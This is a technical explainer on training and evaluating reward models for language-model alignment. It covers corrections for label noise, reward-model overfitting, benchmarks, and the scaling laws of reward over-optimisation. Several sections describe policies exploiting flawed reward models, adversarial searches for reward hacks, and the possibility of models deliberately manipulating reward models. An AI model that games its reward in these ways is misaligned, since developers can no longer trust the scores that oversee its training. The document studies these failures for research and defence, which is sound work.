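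A low rate of flagged labels does not prove that the labels are right, either. If annotators consistently reward length, the model learns to predict that preference, so its predictions agree with those labels and give no basis for flagging them.

### Changing the loss

Several corrections keep all the data and change the loss. The ordinary loss is L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. In DPO, these scores are implicit in the policy.

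Label smoothing treats each label as probably right and possibly wrong:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) L(Δ) + ε L(−Δ).

With label smoothing at ε = 0.2, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a gap of 1.39 and rises if the gap gets larger. Smoothing therefore makes sense if the developer worries that the model will become too certain about individual labels, but it worsens the bias from random flips. When flips make a true preference of 90% appear in the data as 74%, smoothing lowers the fitted preference further, to 64%, and the gap to 0.59.

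Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO, which subtracts the loss for the opposite label:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) L(Δ) − ε L(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, let Δ be the true winner's score minus the true loser's. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong label swaps Δ and −Δ. The average of the numerator is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) L(Δ) − ε L(−Δ)] + ε[(1 − ε) L(−Δ) − ε L(Δ)].

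The L(−Δ) terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(Δ) = (1 − 2ε) L(Δ). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives the ordinary loss on the correct label, so training works, on average over many flips, as if the labels were clean. In the example, the fitted preference rises from 74% back to 90%.

Wang and colleagues use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of seeing the label after possible flips:

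flip-model loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)].

They call this loss unbiased, whereas Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had earlier called the same loss (apart from a constant) biased. Both descriptions are correct. The loss is biased in that its average value differs from that of the clean loss, but unbiased in that it is lowest at the true preference, given the right flip rate and enough data.

The losses treat surprising labels very differently. This table shows how strongly one pair pulls its score gap towards the label when ε = 0.2. A negative number means the pair pulls the gap away from the label.

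| Loss | Model contradicts the label by 3 points | Scores are equal | Model agrees with the label by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Flip model | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Robust DPO has a larger gradient than the ordinary loss on every pair, including those with flipped labels, and relies on correct labels to outweigh the errors. This is risky for a model large enough to memorise individual pairs, because the loss on each pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. The flip-model loss has almost no gradient on pairs where the model strongly favours the response labelled as worse. This protects the model from many wrong labels, but also makes its confident mistakes hard to correct.

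Robust DPO and the flip model both assume that errors are random and that the developer knows their rate. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the corrected preference in the example is 80%. If the developer assumes 30%, the formula gives 110%, and the score gap grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate is harmless for their loss, but the proof assumes that everyone truly prefers the same response. When people's preferences differ, the correction treats disagreement as error. For example, in a dataset without mistakes, assuming a 20% flip rate turns a real 75–25 split into 92–8.

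Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method, robust DPO, on film reviews written by GPT-2 Large, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of the labels flipped. The average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched training on clean labels. When they instead trained a reward model and then used PPO, smoothing helped, raising the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust loss raised it further, to 0.94. The test was favourable because the flips were random, the researchers knew the rate, and they had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

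Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B on the HH dialogues show similar differences. The figures are win rates over the starting model.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Flip-model loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

On UltraFeedback without added flips, the flip-model loss raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.4% to 74.3% and that of Qwen3-8B from 56.3% to 60.6%. The loss may have corrected errors already in the data, or it may have kept the policy from fitting some pairs too closely. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody knows which original labels are wrong.

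Label errors that depend on the pair are harder to correct. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that label smoothing and robust DPO resist these errors moderately well, and that a method that learns each pair's probability of being flipped does better. A correction can also lower accuracy. In *Learning Where It Matters*, with 40% length-dependent flips, ordinary DPO reaches 52.0% accuracy, while Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that the policy fits badly, reaches 44.9%. The policy had probably learned the pattern in the errors, so it fit the correctly labeled pairs badly and Dr.DPO gave them less weight.

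### Filtering out doubtful pairs

Confidence filtering discards pairs on which a model does not clearly favour one response. Gao and colleagues used their gold model to compute σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the higher-scoring response, and kept only pairs for which this value was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but consistently improved the policy when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian, because those errors occur mostly in pairs with similar scores. It did not help with random flips, which are equally common at every level of confidence. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse with all three kinds of noise.

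The filter evidently used only the size of the gap, not its direction, since the gold model's ranking would have revealed every flipped label. Because developers have no gold model, they also have to use an ordinary reward model, whose confidence is less reliable.

Another kind of filter discards labels that contradict a model's ranking. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and the filtering model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, independently of the labelling errors. The model's rankings then contradict 35% of all labels, made up of 15% that are wrong and 20% that are correct. Discarding these cuts the error rate from 20% to about 8%, but more than half of the discarded labels are correct.

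When a model filters out labels it disagrees with, the correct labels it removes are those it gets wrong, and a new model would learn the most from them. They might include a preference for a short correct answer over a long wrong one, or a judgment based on a subtle error that only a careful annotator noticed. If the developer trains the next reward model on the filtered data, the old model's mistakes pass to the new one, and a test set filtered the same way will not reveal them. Removing pairs of responses that are close in quality also leaves the new model with fewer examples of small differences.

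*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a gentler method that reduces the weight of doubtful pairs, and measures how much of the reduction falls on wrong labels. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. Flipped pairs received 26–51% of the total reduction in weight, about twice what chance would give, and the rest fell on pairs that had not been flipped. The resulting policy still won 53–55% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. Correcting for the added flips cannot alone explain a win over unflipped data, so the weighting must also help in some other way.

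### Weighting annotators by reliability

When several people label each pair, their records help researchers judge whose labels to trust. Suppose two annotators who are each right 60% of the time choose response a, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses b. If their errors are independent and both responses are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that a is better are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so there is an 80% probability that b is better, although the majority chose a.

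Nobody knows the annotators' accuracy in advance, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates it together with the true labels. Its method, RGPO, has four steps.

1. It gives each annotator a table of probabilities for choosing a, choosing b or calling a tie, depending on which of these is the true answer.
2. Expectation-maximisation, which MaxMin-RLHF used to find groups of annotators, here estimates the true answers and the tables in alternation.
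3. It removes pairs whose most likely true answer is a tie. An annotator's reliability, q, is the average probability of giving the right label across the three possible answers.
4. It weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. If P is the share of reliability behind one response, the agreement is s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), and the DPO loss for that pair is multiplied by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a constant.

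The weighting is mild. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair still has 0.50. The larger change is the removal of ties, which make up 29% of pairs on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with 12% on both under simple averaging.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the pair weights, the win rate was 37.5%, so most of the benefit came from estimating the true labels and removing ties. Filtering by the annotators' stated confidence gave a win rate of 36.1%. However, RGPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard from 78.2% to 77.1%.

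The method assumes that each pair has one true answer and that annotators err independently of each other. If most annotators prefer longer responses, the algorithm treats their choice as correct and marks those who disagree as unreliable. It can also mark people with unusual tastes as unreliable, although their disagreement is not error. The method also needs enough labels from each person. The lowest reliability scores on MultiPref belonged mostly to people who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list in place of an annotator's identity, which may combine several people into one.

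### Leaving out labels that contradict similar examples

SelectiveRM, the method of Pan and colleagues, looks for labels that disagree with those of similar responses. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. One collection contains the labelled items and the other contains the reward model's predictions for the same items. The cost of matching label i with prediction j is

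C(i, j) = ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + ℓ(label i, prediction j).

Here z(i) is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, so the first term is small when two items are similar. The second term is the loss if the prediction for item j were used for label i. Each of the N items can contribute at most 1/N to the matching. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, while partial transport matches only a fraction κ, selecting the matches that minimize the total of the two terms. The reward model then trains on the matched part.

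For example, suppose one response is labeled "bad", but the model predicts "good" for all the responses that resemble it. Matching the label with one of those responses gives a large loss, and matching it with a less similar response that the model predicts is "bad" gives a large distance. If κ is 0.8, the method leaves out 20% of the labels, and this one is likely to be among them. The method repeats the matching as the model's predictions change.

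The method allows the error rate to vary between items, but it assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores and that correct labels fit this pattern better than wrong ones. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ by one digit and have almost identical representations. If most such solutions are correct, the method may discard the correct label "bad" on a solution with an error. The method also keeps wrong labels that share a consistent bias, such as favoring longer responses, because they agree with each other. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that errors resembling a systematic pattern could defeat the method. Their theoretical guarantee also covers only the items that the method keeps.

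They tested it on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF with 20% of the labels flipped at random, training a small network on top of a frozen language model. The average squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of the competing methods came close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained against the PKU-SafeRLHF reward model, the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

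In these main tests, every label had the same chance of being flipped, so the tests did not cover errors that are more likely on some items than on others. Pan and colleagues also set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate. On the HH data, this would leave out 39% of the items, including many whose only fault may be that the rejected response was good, though not as good as the chosen one.

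## How a reward model overfits its comparison data

A reward model can overfit even when every label in its training data is correct. It overfits when its predictions keep improving on the training comparisons but stop improving, or get worse, on new ones.

Overfitting in a reward model can refer to three failures. The model may memorise individual labels, including mistaken ones. It may learn features that accompany good responses in the data but don't make them good. It may also rank pairs correctly but give the responses extreme scores, because the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between a correctly ranked pair's scores widens. Memorisation lowers accuracy on new pairs from the same source. Relying on misleading features often lowers accuracy only on pairs from a different source. Extreme scores may not affect accuracy, since it depends only on which score is higher.

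### Memorised labels

Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey that fitting the last layer of a reward model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of these features. If a dataset has 4,096 pairs whose differences are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the last layer can fit any set of labels, even random ones. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the model can memorise far more pairs.

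High accuracy on the training data can be a sign of overfitting. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. A reward model that had learned exactly what annotators prefer would agree with 80% of the labels. A model that agrees with 95% must have fitted at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

A reward model memorises responses more easily when they recur across comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank up to nine responses to a prompt, so a single response could appear in eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the InstructGPT reward model overfitted within one pass through the data. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from one ranking in the same update.

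### Why the scores keep growing

With Δ again standing for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the slope of the loss −log σ(Δ) is

d(loss)/dΔ = −σ(−Δ) = −1 / (1 + e^Δ).

The slope is negative for every value of Δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. The slope quickly approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it. If one pair's gap could change freely, starting from 0 and moving in very small steps, widening it would take the following amounts of training.

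| Score gap | Predicted chance of the observed label | Push towards a wider gap | Training needed, relative to a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 1× |
| 3 | 95% | 0.047 | 8× |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 56× |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 8,100× |

In a real dataset, training on one pair also changes the gap for others. If thousands of pairs differ in the same easily recognised way, training on them moves the same weights in the same direction, and the gap grows much faster than the table implies.

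Collecting several labels for each pair would limit the growth of the reward gap between the two responses, because when the labels disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so only similar pairs with the opposite label limit the gap.

The size of the gaps between scores affects policy training. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the KL penalty weight β, so a developer can undo it by doubling β. Uneven growth is harder to undo. If gaps grow most where a difference is easy to recognise, training pushes the policy hardest to change the most recognisable features of its responses, whether or not annotators cared much about them. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so larger gaps alone do not affect it.

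### Restraining the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the source of the growing gaps inside the network. The last layer multiplies a list of weights, w, by the hidden state, h, which is the list of numbers representing the prompt and response. The gap between responses a and b is therefore

Δ = w · (h(a) − h(b)) = ‖w‖ × ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ × cos ψ,

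where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between w and the difference in hidden states. In their experiments ‖w‖ started near 1 and stayed there. The gap could then widen only if the two hidden states moved apart or their difference lined up better with w. The distance between them grew throughout training, and it grew unevenly, with a long tail of pairs that ended up very far apart. Hong and colleagues propose that the resulting spread in the lengths of the hidden states is the main cause of overfitting.

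Hong and colleagues treated a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on 51,200 examples with responses from 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on both together. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement with the gold ranking, where 1 means an identical ranking and −1 a reversed one. For one ordinary Bradley-Terry model, τ was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new language models. If there were no ties, it put 85% of pairs in the right order in the first case and 79% in the second. They call this over-optimisation, but it is overfitting of the reward model and happens before any policy training.

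Their remedy adds a term to the loss for each batch, the group of pairs behind one update:

penalty = λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

They compared five losses, and the reward model trained with this penalty agreed best with the gold reward in all four settings, including new pairs from familiar prompts and models. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two of the reward models. The gold score levelled off in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

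It is less clear why the penalty works. Its slope depends only on the batch average, so it is the same for every response, although the paper describes the penalty as a force proportional to each response's score and strongest on outliers. A pair with scores of 10 and −10, for example, adds nothing to the average and incurs no penalty. The penalty directly restrains the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain, so any effect on the gaps between scores must be indirect.

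The results for the alternative losses only partly support the diagnosis. A loss that pushes scores further apart did worse than the ordinary loss, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. A loss that divides out the size of the scores should have removed the problem, but it did worse than the ordinary loss in every setting. It may have failed because it limits confidence in any label to 80%.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a larger public dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, which presents better and worse responses in both plain and elaborate styles. The more elaborate response is the worse one in the hard pairs and the better one in the easy pairs.

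| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalised reward models improved on hard pairs but got worse on easy ones by a similar amount. They relied less on style but were no better at judging quality when the styles matched. Relying less on style can still be useful in policy training. The policy trained with the λ = 0.001 reward model gave responses on AlpacaEval that were 39% shorter on average than those from the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its length-controlled win rate was 9.0% compared with 8.4%, which the paper reports as a 7% increase. On the benchmark's 805 prompts, that difference is about five answers and could be chance.

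A developer can also transform the reward model's scores before training the policy, without changing the model itself. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the score r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a reference response. Raising a response from 3 points below the reference to 1 point above it then adds 2.7 to the reward, but raising it from 3 above to 10 above adds only 0.05. The transformation also helps when a developer adds two rewards together. A response at +10 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness beats one at +2 for both if the raw scores are added, but loses by a wide margin if the transformed scores are added.

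### Features that predict a choice without causing it

A reward model with bounded scores can still base them on the wrong features. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, a 2025 ICML paper, treats this as a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from correlations. Causal misidentification occurs when a reward model learns to rely on a feature that merely accompanies what annotators prefer. Length is a familiar example, but this can happen with any feature.

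Suppose annotators care only about correctness and every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer. A strong model wrote most of the correct answers and usually adds headings, so 90% of correct answers have headings and only 10% of wrong ones do. In 81% of pairs, only the correct answer has headings. In 1%, only the wrong answer has them, and in the other 18%, both answers or neither have them. A reward model that scores answers only on headings, and picks at random when the scores tie, gets 90% of the pairs right, both in the training data and in held-out data from the same source. Once the policy adds headings to every answer, the reward model is right half the time.

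Causal inference usually relies on three assumptions, and ordinary preference data can violate each of them:

- Overlap means that the relevant combinations of features all occur in the data. In the example, only 1% of pairs set a plain correct answer against a wrong one with headings, and only those pairs show that correctness matters more.
- Unconfoundedness means that nothing unrecorded affects both what people judge and what they prefer. If users write their own prompts, programmers may ask most of the questions about code and also like terse answers. The reward model then learns that questions about code call for terse answers, which may not suit a beginner.
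- Consistency means that a given comparison leads to a definite choice, however it came to be in the dataset. Annotators who change their answer on a second viewing violate this.

The ICML paper recommends deliberate interventions instead of relying on whatever comparisons are available. A developer could add or remove the headings in an answer, change nothing else and ask for a new judgement, or could assign prompts to annotators at random. The headings test requires someone to suspect headings first, and a language model asked to remove them may also change the wording.

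Developers can test a reward model without new labels by changing its inputs in ways that should leave the ranking the same. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrote inputs in ways that preserved their meaning or the correct ranking, and the accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, sometimes to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the loss of accuracy by about half on Chat Hard, a set of difficult comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark, and also helped with kinds of rewriting absent from the training data. Responses obtained with this reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with responses obtained with an ordinary one.

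Developers can also search for misleading features automatically. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write poor, unusual responses that a reward model scores highly. The policy found such responses even for Nemotron 340B, a very large reward model. The researchers added these responses to the reward model's training data as bad examples, and policies later trained against the reward model exploited it less. This method only catches bad responses that the attacking policy can find and that the researchers can recognise as bad without relying on the same reward model.

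### Why high held-out accuracy is a weak guarantee

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparison pairs set aside before training that the reward model ranks correctly. It is an average over the responses in the data, but training moves the policy towards whichever responses score highest, even if they were rare in the data.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally common in the data. The true value is 1 for 999 of them and 0 for the other. A reward model scores the 999 correctly but gives the bad response a 2. Its average error is only 0.002, and a test set of 500 random pairs has a 37% chance of not containing the bad response. Yet the policy that maximises the score produces the bad response every time.

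*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It defines regret as how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one under the true reward. If the data covers every possibility, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to lead to high regret. In the example, the average error would have to be below 0.001 to rule out the bad outcome. With a million equally common responses, it would have to be below one in a million, and language models can write far more responses than that.

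Fluri and colleagues show that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not always remove the problem. Suppose the starting policy in the example writes all 1,000 responses equally often. The optimised policy then writes the bad response 0.3% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 1, and 96% of the time with β = 0.1.

These are worst-case results, since they show that a harmful reward model can exist and not that ordinary training produces one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give reasons for more optimism about limited training. They studied policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, using a simplified policy with exact updates. In their simplest case, training changes a response's logit (the number that sets its probability) at the rate

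π(y) × (r(y) − average score under the current policy).

Training therefore barely reinforces a response that the policy almost never writes, even if its score is far too high. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on such responses barely affect the policy for a given length of training, but the limit on how common those responses can be shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This result is compatible with Fluri and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the policy after full optimisation. How much protection an accurate reward model gives depends on how hard the developer optimises against it.

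### Accurate reward models that barely separate responses

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still be of little use. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which measures how spread out the scores are across responses sampled from the policy for a given prompt. Accuracy doesn't capture this spread because it depends only on the order of the scores.

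A policy might write the best response, A, half the time, the middle response, B, almost half the time, and the worst response, C, almost never.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

The policy can improve only by writing A more often than B. Training pushes it to do so in proportion to the gap between their scores, so the push is initially 100 times stronger with the less accurate reward model. Nearly all of reward model 1's score range goes to separating C from the others, although the policy hardly ever writes C.

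Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the score, and to any policy that picks tokens through the usual softmax function. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

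Razin and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some perfectly accurate reward models produced worse policies than less accurate ones, and training on a substitute reward with higher variance could give better results than training on the true reward. They also found that the best reward model for one policy was not the best for another. Different policies produce different responses, and a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but similar scores to another's.

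These results suggest that shrinking every score gap can prevent extreme scores but slow the policy's training. If all the gaps are too small, raising the learning rate or rescaling the scores can compensate. Neither helps reward model 1 much, because the effect of its wide gap between B and C grows by the same factor as the effect of its other gaps.

Shang and colleagues add that some errors speed up training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and a bad one 49%, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. By the formula above, the initial push is 0.0074 for the excellent response and 0.12 for the mediocre one, because the mediocre one is much more common. The policy can then settle on mediocre responses for a long time. If the reward model instead scores the mediocre response 0, which an accuracy test would count as an error, the push on it becomes slightly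 negative and the push on the excellent response rises to 0.0099.

### How developers test reward models

The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Its 2025 successor, *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, has about 1,900 prompts. Most are new requests from real users, because prompts that also appear in tests of the policy could make a reward model look more useful than it is. In most categories, a reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. These categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Another category, one of the few tests to penalise arbitrary differences in scores, contains questions with several correct answers. The reward model must score all of them above the wrong ones, without large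 gaps between the correct answers' scores.

When RewardBench 2 was released, reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a reward model to score a good response above three bad ones. A model that wins each comparison 90% of the time, independently, beats all three only 73% of the time.

Malik and colleagues found that the scores predicted best-of-n results well, but a high score was not enough to predict PPO results. Policies did worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of taking the top model from the leaderboard. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy.

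Newer benchmarks test for particular weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs in which a flawed response resembles a good one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, lawyers prepared the good responses and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. The rewritten responses were only 1% longer on average, so reward models could not use length to identify them. Eight public reward models preferred the good response in 68–84% of test pairs, but each scored below 70% on at least one type of flaw. One model preferred the good response in only 21% of the pairs where the flaw was missing caveats.

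The same eight models were also tested on the hard part of RM-Bench, and their scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of only about 0.5. The best model on RewardHackBench scored 84% there and 55% on RM-Bench, while a smaller model from the same developer scored 83% and 69%. The ranking of reward models therefore depends heavily on which flaws the benchmark includes.

HARVE is a way to correct such flaws without retraining. It takes pairs on which a reward model preferred the flawed response, averages the difference between the two responses' hidden states, and removes the part of the weights w that responds to that direction. This raised accuracy on the targeted types of flaw by 15 to 36 points across the eight models. Some of the gain may come from recognising GPT-5-mini's style, because it wrote the flawed responses in both the training and test pairs. Seven of the eight models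 also improved on RM-Bench, which used different responses, but some lost accuracy in code or mathematics.

None of these scores measures the policy directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in best-of-n, search or reinforcement learning. They also report that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by giving more weight to ranking errors that would do more harm in policy training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on the task it will perform,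 for example by measuring the quality of the responses it picks in best-of-n.

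## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward model

Training against an imperfect reward model usually improves the policy at first, but later the proxy reward (the score that training raises) keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

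### An experiment with a model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because they would have to compare responses from many stages of many training runs, and the differences are often small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. (This is a different team from the Gao, Alon and Metzler who added noise to preference labels.) The experiment had four steps.

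1. They took InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the gold reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the response it scored higher. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.
4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both rewards along the way. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

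The scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged 0, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of 1. The labels contained no mistakes, because the gold model's choice was correct by definition. Any gap between the two rewards therefore came from the proxy's limited size and data.

Other researchers have since reproduced the rise and fall with public models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports it for PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. DPO shows the same pattern.

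### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold reward if d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α_bon − β_bon × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α_RL − β_RL × log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, and these βs are unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α means more improvement early, and a larger β means the improvement fades sooner.

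With illustrative constants α_bon = 1 and β_bon = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = α_bon / (2β_bon) = 2. The divergence at the peak is d² = 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
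| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples, and the gold reward declines slowly after its peak. It would return to its starting level only at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. A developer using best-of-n with these constants would waste a lot of computation before seriously reducing the gold reward.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α_RL/β_RL − 1), so a small change in β_RL can move the peak a long way. If α_RL = 1 and β_RL = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence (d²) of 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. Lowering β_RL to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there to 1.79.

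Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted new results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has less support near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which grew roughly in proportion to d.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need separate formulas because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that the starting policy already writes, while each reinforcement learning update builds on the previous one. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much two methods have optimised. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead made the methods look more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gained less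 gold reward for the same proxy reward, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

### Bigger reward models, more data and bigger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. For both methods, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same at every size, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by making the peak later and higher.

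More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four times as much new data improved the gold reward substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss comes from size or data. This applies to proxies trained in the same way on labels from one source, so it does not contradict the evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide to policy training.

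When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly identical. This was surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues warned that the laws could break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

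### Selecting on noise

The simplest explanation for the gap between proxy and gold is that choosing a high score partly means choosing a lucky error. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality q plus an error e, that both follow normal distributions centred on 0, and that they are independent. For a response with a given proxy reward, the expected quality is

expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

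If quality and error each have a variance of 1, on average half of a response's proxy reward comes from its quality. The response with the highest proxy reward out of 100 then has an average proxy reward of 3.5 and an average gold reward of 1.8. Choosing by true quality would have given an average gold reward of 2.5. If the error variance is only 0.25, on average 80% of the proxy reward comes from quality.

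Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient, but a higher proxy reward still always means a higher expected gold reward, because the fraction in the formula is a positive constant. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so at least one of the assumptions must have been wrong.

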